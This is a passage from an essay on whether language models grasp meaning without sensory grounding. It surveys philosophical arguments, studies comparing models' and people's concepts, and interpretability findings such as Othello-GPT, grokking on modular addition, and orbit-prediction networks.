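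Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. If a child can recognise horses and stripes by sight, the words "horse" and "stripes" are grounded for her. If someone then tells her a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. Most words can therefore get their grounding from other words. Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues calculated in 2016 that about 1 per cent of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the rest, directly or in steps.

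A language model learns from stories, manuals and arguments as well as definitions, so it has far more to learn from than someone with only a dictionary. But if it trains only on text, everything it learns from is still language. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad says that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that connects people's words to things through their senses and movements. He suggests that they do well anyway partly because of constraints "inherent in human language at scale". If so, grounding may be essential to meaning and yet affect the quality of a model's answers less than one might expect from premise 3.

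### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that doesn't grasp meaning would also perform worse. In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through a cable on the sea floor. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it eventually learns to predict B's replies very well. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

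The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for an opinion. The octopus can reply with general praise, because B has often praised A's ideas, but it couldn't build the catapult or find a fault in the design. Later, A reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

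Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks or bytes. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker wants to communicate. They conclude that nobody could learn meaning from form alone, and predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" (quoted in Chalmers, 2024, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*).

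Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and its replies were useless. Current models can give sensible advice about bears, sticks and catapults, partly because their training text contains a lot about all three. The octopus overheard only two people, who didn't need to explain to each other what a stick was.

A defender of the octopus argument could fairly ask for tests that go beyond the training text. The unfamiliar games and new mathematics of 2026 are tests of that kind, and models did well on them, although neither involves building anything out of wood and rope. But no result could disprove the prediction that a model would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, because a model that has passed every test so far might still fail a more sensitive one. To be useful, the prediction has to specify which tasks form alone can't prepare a system for.

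### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's outputs mean nothing. They hold that the outputs can have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have.

To support the claim about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window. Everyone else recognizes it, but she mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." They expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, her word "bat" meant the animal because she had the animal in mind, even though her listeners would naturally think of the cricket bat. Similarly, when someone says "There is something in the boot," in Canada they may be talking about footwear, and in Britain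 about a car.

They then extend the point to all words. Any set of sounds or marks could have endlessly many meanings, and the conventions of English help only if the speaker is following those conventions rather than others. The speaker doesn't have to think about this consciously, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she said "bat".

One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples makes the claim less of a problem for language models. In it, Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. They accept that her report gets its meaning from the earlier speaker's intentions. They think such cases are rare among people, but much of what a language model does is pass on words that others have used.

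They support the claim that models lack the right intentions by describing how models process text. A model first converts words into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whether it refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The same type of network could process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers indicates that they stand for language. Training also rewards the model for predicting tokens, not for communicating.

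The point about "bat" is true only at the start of the process. As attention brings in information from the surrounding words, the model's state at "bat" comes to differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket, which helps the model translate the word correctly. The earlier experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude also suggests that a model can have an internal state that explains its words, roughly as Sita's thought explains hers.

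Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this state is only another pattern of numbers, which people could interpret in endlessly many ways. But the same is true of a pattern of firing neurons. If some neurons in Sita's brain are about bats, something must make them about bats, and the question is whether a language model could have the same thing or a good substitute.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form a sentence. Readers can pretend that someone wrote it, which gives it "ersatz" meaning, and they can even learn from it. This explains how people can use meaningless answers, but not why so many of the answers are right, since an ant might write one true sentence by luck but wouldn't keep answering tax questions correctly.

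### What makes "elm" about elms

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was roughly the same, a large tree that loses its leaves in autumn. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Philosophers disagree about why, and their theories have different consequences for a model trained only on text.

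Putnam's explanation was that people rely on experts. Foresters can recognise elms, and everyone else's use of the word "elm" depends on theirs. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them and pass it on, and later speakers refer to that person because a chain of uses leads back to the naming. In one example, a student called Lucy reads on a website that the mathematician Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when in fact Gödel did. When Lucy repeats the mistake, she still says something about Peano, although her only belief about him is false.

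Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who give this example, argue that language models can refer in the same way. The models' training text comes from people who used "elm" to refer to elms, so a model's "elm" can refer to elms too. On this account, a model can refer to elms without any contact with them, just as Lucy can refer to Peano without having met him.

Kripke required a learner to intend to use a name to refer to the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark has started a new chain. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must be very slight, and see no clear argument that a model could have it or that it couldn't.

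Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the problem of shared names. If a model's use of "Muhammad" refers to whoever was the main source of its information linked to the name, the model might refer to a famous boxer when it tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score. But the customer's message is also a source, and an account of reference could give it more weight in that conversation.

Putnam doubted that machines could refer in this way. In 1981 he argued that a program that chatted about apples without being able to sense them would not be referring to apples, because the connection through its programmers' experience was too weak. He was thinking of programs written by a few people, not of a model trained on the writing of millions. Even if he was too strict, this kind of reference doesn't require much understanding. Putnam could refer to elms, for example, though he knew little about them.

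Other philosophers think that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models could have meanings of this kind. The concept of an elm is connected to trees, lopsided leaves, winged seeds and Dutch elm disease. A model that makes these connections and draws the right conclusions from them has much of the concept, probably more than Putnam had.

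But the same set of relations can fit different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of "and". A sentence of the form "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltages in place of true and false, without being about truth. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that people there call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches". His double there would have the same vague idea of an "elm" as he had, but would be talking about beeches.

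The severity of this problem depends on how many relations there are and whether anything anchors them. Suppose you are trying to match six words to red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple, which you could do in 720 ways. If you learn which words stand for neighbouring colours in a circle, only 12 ways remain, because you could still turn the circle to any of six positions, flipped or not. If someone then shows you which word means red, two remain, and if they also show you orange, only one does. You can't work out what the words stand for from these relations alone, but with enough relations you need very few examples.

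Text seems to contain many of these relations. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that a language model trained on text about colours organises the colours in almost the same way as a model that also learns from images.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look instead at the function of a system's internal states. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is the reason evolution kept hearts. According to Rhee, they set two conditions for a state inside a model to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system's history must have selected the state for carrying it. A state could therefore be about elms, even in a model without a body or a camera, if it carried information about elms and training kept it for that reason.

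It isn't always clear what training has selected a model's internal state to do. If the model only learns to predict text, the state's function might be to track the word "elm" rather than the tree. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that later training also amounts to predicting tokens. But when people give low ratings to false answers about elms, or a program rejects code that doesn't work, training can favour a state because it carries correct information about something other than the next word.

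It is hard to establish that a particular system's symbols have come to be about things in the world. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, distinguish what a mechanism contributes now from why the system kept it. They found evidence of a present contribution in a simple grid world and in a set of word vectors, but could not confirm why the mechanism had been kept. The grid-world agent also interpreted individual symbols accurately but failed on a combination that the researchers had held back. A test of grounding therefore has to include new combinations as well as familiar symbols.

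For Harnad, "elm" gets its meaning from elms that someone has seen or touched, or from other words that lead back to the senses. Putnam's use of the word meets this condition because he had seen trees and leaves, but a text-only model's use does not, even if the model gives excellent advice about Dutch elm disease.

Rhee thinks a model's reference can be real in a limited way, even though it may come entirely from human language. We judge what other people's words refer to by whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and keep to the subject, because we can't look inside them to check. Rhee argues that training can turn the traces of these human practices into stable patterns inside a model, without giving it human understanding.

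Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get round the grounding problem without solving it, because they use content that people have already grounded. To make this precise, let P_human(h) be the claims that an ideally informed person in situation h could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the claims that a reader draws from a model's answer. The answer is sound if

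P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every claim in the answer is also one the person could have reached. A claim outside that set is a hallucination. A sound answer can still be false, because reliable sources are sometimes wrong.

In this framework, people also have direct experience of the world, which models lack. If you want to know whether the elm in your garden is dying, you can go and look, but a text-only model has to rely on what you tell it. This limits the work it can do, but the problem is a lack of information about one tree, and a forester on the telephone would have the same problem.

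### What people born blind know about colour

Locke thought that no explanation could make a person born blind understand colour. Such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow but imagine yellow is a kind of texture. If Locke was right, we should expect people born blind to know isolated facts about colours but be unable to reason about them.

Manrara and Bedny asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults what colours various things were, from bananas to cars, and how likely two things of the same kind were to be the same colour. The blind participants were less likely to know that bananas are yellow. But the National Eye Institute (2021), describing research from the same university, reports that people born blind understand just as well as sighted people that two bananas will probably be the same colour, and why. This is almost the opposite of what Locke's view would lead us to expect, since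 blind people were more likely to lack the isolated facts than this understanding.

Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. But there are gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

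So people can learn a lot about colour without seeing it, much of it from language, but this doesn't show that language alone would be enough. A person born blind can still touch, smell and peel a banana, and knows from experience what it is like to sense the qualities of things, while a text-only model has no such experience.

### Comparing people's and models' concepts

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a concept a model can learn without a body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six covered the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five covered movements of different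 body parts. The researchers compared the models' ratings with existing ratings from thousands of people.

They then asked whether each model resembled individual people as closely as people resemble one another. Across four models and seven general scales, the models showed no clear shortfall in 16 of the 28 comparisons. The models did much worse on the senses (4 of 24) and movement (2 of 20), and all six of those successes were GPT-4's.

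Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement than about how things look, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The rating scales also make the results harder to interpret. A person can draw on her own memories when she rates how much she experiences a flower by smelling it, but a model has to predict what people would say. A bad rating might only mean that the model is poor at predicting how people use the scale.

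Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found evidence that this is part of the problem. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of English words, then tested it on a separate set of 1,572 words. The model's overall pattern of sensory and movement ratings became more like people's, with similarity rising from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 is a perfect match.

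Training on Dutch ratings raised the similarity for English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also improved on movement, from 0.105 to 0.345. The training gave the model examples of how people rate words, without giving it a new sense. Training on the same kind of information presented as questions and answers helped much less, so the model may have improved partly by getting better at giving ratings.

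Models differ more from people when the task doesn't specify what is important about a word. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list properties or situations that came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. A person asked about art might list a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The models mentioned emotions and inner states less often than people did, and gave more words merely associated with the noun.

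The researchers measured how closely the models' mix of properties for each noun matched people's. The best model's correlation was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models weren't reliably better. But when the researchers asked the models to rate words on given scales, the best one came within about 0.1 of the human level.

The models therefore contain a lot of information about how abstract words connect to human experience, but it doesn't come up in their answers as it does in people's. The figure of 0.97 also comes from comparing group averages, and one person's list would match the average less closely. It is unclear how much this affects the quality of a model's work. A lawyer doesn't need to think of a particular courtroom when she hears the word "justice", though a novelist might write better if she did.

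In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick proposes looking for measurable differences between text-only systems and grounded ones. If there are none, there is little reason to say that grounding helps explain human behaviour. The rating studies do find differences, so grounding, or something that usually comes with it, seems to matter for how people think about words. Whether it matters for human-level work depends on whether the differences also appear in that work.

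### Whether thought requires senses

Chalmers accepts that some concepts may require the senses but denies that thought in general does. He asks us to imagine a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might begin with arithmetic and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The philosopher Avicenna described a similar case in the eleventh century, in which a man created floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, would still be sure that he existed.

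Chalmers argues that if we can coherently imagine a pure thinker, we should accept that one is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise. One reason might be that all thought has some hidden feature that depends on the senses, but he doesn't find a convincing candidate. Research on concepts suggests that people's idea of red depends partly on vision, but there is much less evidence that their idea of the number two depends on any sense.

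A pure thinker could think about far more if it were given language. If someone told it that Obama came from Hawaii and became president in 2009, it could think about Obama through its connection to the people who use his name. It still couldn't fully grasp what red looks like or what riding a bicycle involves, although it might know a great deal about both.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a system without senses could not possibly think. But it doesn't show that training on text produces a thinker, which Chalmers doesn't claim, or that a pure thinker could do the full range of human work. Lacking the full concept of red would matter to someone who restores paintings, even if it might not matter to an accountant.

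### What images and sound add

A model typically divides a picture into small squares and turns each one into a vector, which it processes alongside the vectors for words. It can do much the same with short slices of sound. A photograph gives the model a more direct connection to an elm than a forester's description does, because light from the tree produced the image. The photograph also helps connect the word "elm" to shapes and colours, and training can reward the model for identifying the tree correctly. Even on Harnad's account, this could be the beginning of grounding.

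Searle would say that the pixels are only more symbols. But light reaches a person's brain as nerve pulses, so a signal can still have meaning when it arrives as a code. Chalmers thinks it matters more whether the model has any sensory experience, which he considers far from obvious. If it did, it might be able to grasp the concept of red fully.

Images seem to bring some of a model's ratings closer to people's. In an earlier version of their study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) report a correlation of 0.27 between people's ratings on the visual scale and those of GPT-3.5, which learned only from text. For GPT-4, which also learned from images, the correlation was 0.76. In the published study, GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of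 the differences in improvement between scales, but only 26 per cent for Google's models.

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and its developers have published few details of its training. A model that can process images may also still give poor ratings. GPT-4o-mini can process images, but its visual ratings correlated slightly negatively with people's before Wu and colleagues gave it extra training. Chlapanis and colleagues found that learning from images did not close the gap on abstract words either. That is less surprising, because a photograph can show an elm but can't show something abstract like availability.

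Image input made surprisingly little difference to GPT-4's performance on tasks given entirely in words. Chalmers reports that versions with and without it got the same or very similar scores on law exams and other standardised tests. But some human-level work requires more than text, whatever the right theory of meaning is, because the necessary information comes in another form. For example, a system needs the image to identify a tree from a photograph or find a tumour in a scan.

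Pictures and sound don't provide the experience of moving a body, and Xu and colleagues found that the gap between models and people was widest for movement. Even so, what a model learns from text may be useful for controlling a body. Chalmers notes that researchers have adapted text-only models' representations for physical action with only brief additional training.

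## What has been found inside language models

Disputes about whether a language model understands anything depend partly on how it gets from a question to an answer. Researchers can study this much more closely in a model than in a brain, because they can record every number the network computes, change any of them and run the same text again. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

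Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings about the inside of language models bear on understanding only if we first say what understanding is. Like Kvanvig and Grimm, they take it to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three levels. At the level of concepts, a system connects the many ways one thing can appear. At the level of facts, it connects different things and keeps up with changes in the world. At the level of principles, it has a rule that covers many facts.

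### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

A writer might mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name, call it the orange bridge in San Francisco, or describe it in Korean. In each case, the words that come next often depend on which bridge it is. Training therefore favours an internal state that all these descriptions produce.

The list of numbers that a model keeps for each token can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that a point lies further along a direction when the concept is more strongly present. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions are usually within about a degree of a right angle, so a model can use far more directions than it has dimensions, with little interference between them as long as only a few are active at a time.

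A single artificial neuron takes part in many concepts, which makes the concepts hard for researchers to tell apart. To separate them, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the model's activity using only a few units from a very large set. They then look at which texts and pictures activate each unit.

In 2024, a team at Anthropic led by Adly Templeton used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of directions. One responded strongly only to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in text in several languages. It responded weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

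The team then held the direction at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually explained that it had none. Now it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables. It kept returning to the bridge whatever the topic.

The intervention shows that the direction affects what Claude writes, which a correlation could not show. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so the experiment is better evidence of what the direction can do than of what it does in an ordinary conversation. The later experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" is stronger evidence on this second point, because Claude then used the new concept to work out the number of legs. Critics also worry that some of the concepts that sparse autoencoders find are statistical artefacts.

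Other directions were more abstract. One responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, which are all ways of getting from one place to another. None of this would persuade Searle, who would regard a direction as one more symbol. But the bridge direction links words to pictures of the thing they name, which is part of what Harnad asked for.

### Facts: the board in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so you can't tell its current colour just from who placed it.

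In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model received no information that the squares formed a grid or that the game had rules. After training, the move it ranked as most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

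There are far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them all. As a check, the researchers trained a version without any game that opened with the move C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a small, separate network that learns to predict something, such as whether a square is empty, black or white, from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares. Similar probes on an untrained model were wrong about roughly 26 per cent, so the probes were not simply computing the board themselves.

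A model might contain information about the board without using it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the model continue. If the model used the board information, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Scored against the altered boards, the original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, where the average was 0.06 errors and the model could not have memorised the right moves.

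Li has compared the model to a crow that listens to people playing Othello out of its sight and begins to call out legal moves. Seeds are found on its perch, laid out like the discs on the board. If someone rearranges the seeds and the crow's next call fits the new arrangement, it is hard to believe the crow is only repeating sounds.

One reason for doubt was that simple probes, which use a single direction in the model's activity for each feature, were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. Perhaps the pattern found with more complex probes was too tangled to count as a representation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the label on every disc switches with each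 turn. When the researchers used simple probes to look for "mine" and "yours", the probes were right about 99.6 per cent of squares. Adding one of these directions to the model's activity was enough to change how the model recorded a disc.

Othello-GPT therefore tracks a changing situation that it has never observed directly. But the situation is very simple. The board has 64 squares, each with three possible states, and the list of moves is enough to determine them all. Written descriptions of real situations, such as a kitchen or a war, are rarely that complete.

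### Principles: addition on a circle

On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. This is addition modulo 12. In 2023, Nanda and another group of colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to add modulo 113. In this system, 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and subtracting 113 leaves 13. They trained it on some of the 12,769 possible sums with their answers, but gave it no explanation of what the symbols meant.

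The network learned to treat each number as a rotation. If a full turn is 113 steps, each step is about 3.19 degrees. The number 55 becomes a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, or 13 steps. Because a full turn ends where it began, the network doesn't have to subtract 113.

It combines the rotations with a formula from school trigonometry:

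cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

and a similar one for the sine. It then scores every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where a and b are the numbers to be added and k is how many times faster than the basic circle this one turns. The right answer always scores 1.

A single circle doesn't separate the answers well. With k = 1, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998. With k = 10, they score only 0.85, but 24 scores 0.99 because it is almost one full turn away from the right answer, 13. Adding the scores from both circles helps, since 13 gets 2, while 12 and 14 get 1.85 and 24 gets about 1.8. The trained network used five circles, which made the right answer stand out much more.

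The network did not start with this method. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. It happened only when training also penalised large parameters, which favours a compact rule over storing thousands of separate answers.

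To see how the change came about, the researchers tested the network at many stages of training, disabling either the parts that carried out the rotations or everything else. They found that the rule had been forming gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped later, as the penalty removed those answers.

Beckmann and Queloz think that this small network meets the main conditions for understanding why something is so. That is generous, because although the network can apply its rule to new sums, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list, it can't explain an answer or follow someone else's explanation. It would also need more training to switch to addition modulo 114, while a pupil who understood the idea would not. The experiment is still a clear case of prediction training that replaced a table of answers with a principle, which is what Krakauer and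 colleagues mean by doing more with less.

### Several methods at once

Large language models are less tidy. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Others compute its final digit, 5, and its last two digits, 95. Their results add together to favour 95. The rough estimate and the final digit would be enough if the estimate were accurate to within five, because 95 is the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5.

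Claude also uses more than one process to recall a fact. If a sentence begins "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make basketball, football and other sports more likely as the next word. Separately, the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely.

Even Othello-GPT doesn't always depend on its board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that contained a completely correct board with the first that contained the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that the model uses shortcuts, since few squares are empty by then and each is more likely to be a legal move. Yet editing the board still changed the model's late moves, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so it seems to use the board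 and the shortcuts together. A later analysis found parts of the model that tracked how far the game had progressed and favoured edge squares late in the game.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar mixture across a whole language model, OLMo-2 7B. They estimated how sharply the model's prediction error, averaged over many texts, would rise if they changed its parameters slightly in different directions. The average rises sharply for a direction the model uses on many texts, but hardly at all for one it needs only to recite a particular passage, even though the error on that passage rises a great deal.

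The researchers removed the directions with the smallest average effect from three layers. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it could do so for only 3.4 per cent. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
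| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

In one problem about sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as before and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model also lost more accuracy on rarely mentioned facts than on common ones. Its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent, while its accuracy at naming countries' largest cities barely changed.

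If the model could only recite, its logical reasoning should have failed along with its recitation. The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues point out that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised mechanisms that few other tasks use. The edit also had a side effect, making the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

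Removing the contents of Claude's J-space had almost the opposite effect. It ruined two-step reasoning but spared routine abilities. The two studies used different models and methods, but both suggest that reasoning and routine recall depend on partly separate mechanisms.

### The committee

Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a "gigantic committee of drastically varying expertise". Its mechanisms mostly work separately and at the same time. The answer depends on their combined outputs, and no central mechanism decides which ones should count. Some mechanisms apply a learned principle, some use a helpful shortcut, and others only reproduce memorized text.

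This is much closer to Minsky's society of mind, or to Kilov's archipelago inside a single network, than to a mind unified in the sense of working by a few common principles. But the parts share more information than the word "committee" suggests, because each layer adds its results to a running state that later layers can read.

The comparison also explains why Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about trusting these models. As the work on Potemkin understanding argued, good answers are weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a student. One reason is that a machine may rely on a collection of shortcuts, which might get twenty varied problems right and fail on the twenty-first.

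Even a model that has a correct method for judging arguments may not follow it. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and others that respond to whether the statements are plausible. Plausibility can outweigh logic, so a model is more likely to accept a valid argument that all apples are fruits than an equally valid one that some apples are institutions.

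People also use shortcuts and find it harder to judge an argument fairly when its conclusion is absurd. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. Careful people with enough time can do this. It is unclear whether models can do something similar when they write out their reasoning and check it, because most experiments on individual mechanisms examine short answers.

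Krakauer and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They think the inside of a model can resemble a Rube Goldberg machine, which uses an absurd number of parts to do something simple. They cite Anthropic's observation that an accurate account of even a simple response seems to require an enormous diagram of causes, and they take this as a sign of capability without intelligence. But a complete diagram of the neurons a person uses to add 36 and 59 would also be enormous, and nobody concludes from this that the person doesn't understand addition.

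The problem of trust is most serious when nobody can test every case that matters. Researchers can check the small network on all 12,769 sums, and Lean can check every line of a proof. A hospital can't test a model on every future patient, so it needs a reason to think that the method behind the model's past successes will also work on the next patient.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, with the sun at a point called a focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

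F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling apples and the tides, about which Kepler's ellipses have nothing to say.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian laws that explain them. They trained one with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

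The researchers reasoned that if a network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should need only a little extra training to calculate forces. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers.

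The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). Three of the five left out distance. When the researchers gave the planets' true masses, positions and velocities to a simple prediction method, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the test was fair.

They also ran a small test on three large language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the others. The models were told that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although these models could certainly have stated Newton's law. This resembles the cases in which models defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. The test is weaker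 evidence than the main experiment, because it covered only five solar systems and the models had to recognise an unlabelled quantity and write out hundreds of values.

Vafa and colleagues found a related weakness in Othello. They took networks that already predicted legal moves and trained them briefly on new facts about the board. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, so they may have kept only the information they needed to predict those moves. Earlier training on Othello still helped in another test, where a transformer already trained on the game learned to judge which player had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch.

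These results are compatible with the earlier work on Othello-GPT, in which probes and edits showed that the model contains information about the board and uses it to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would rely on the same information when it had to learn a new task from a few examples. That test is harder and closer to what people expect of someone who understands a subject.

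### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with the orbits to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, so it had to learn the layout of space from scratch. It learned this layout only roughly, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points inside the trained network. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

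Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added a little noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, it learned Kepler's approach. Simple probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. With only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

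The same kind of network can therefore arrive at a geometrical description or at a force, depending on how many positions it is given. The network with more positions made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Since the task rewarded accurate prediction, training did not favor Newton's force law. The ellipse is a compact and true description of the orbit rather than a collection of unrelated tricks, but unlike Newton's law, it doesn't also describe how an apple falls.

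The Newtonian result is more limited than it may appear. Every planet in the new experiment orbited a sun with the same pull, whereas the original simulations included suns of very different masses. A planet's location and speed can be worked out from two positions, but the strength of the sun's pull requires a third. Two were enough for the network only because the pull at any given distance never changed. The researchers also read the force from inside the network without testing whether the network could apply it to a new problem. They only conjecture that such a network would cope better with situations unlike its training.

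### What holds in larger models

Othello-GPT has eight layers, the modular-addition network has one, and the orbit networks are tiny compared with a commercial language model. Findings from these networks apply to larger models to different degrees.

The evidence is strongest for concepts, since the bridge direction came from a commercial model. Replacing "France" with "China" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided further evidence, but many similar edits failed, so some concepts may have no single representation that the whole network uses.

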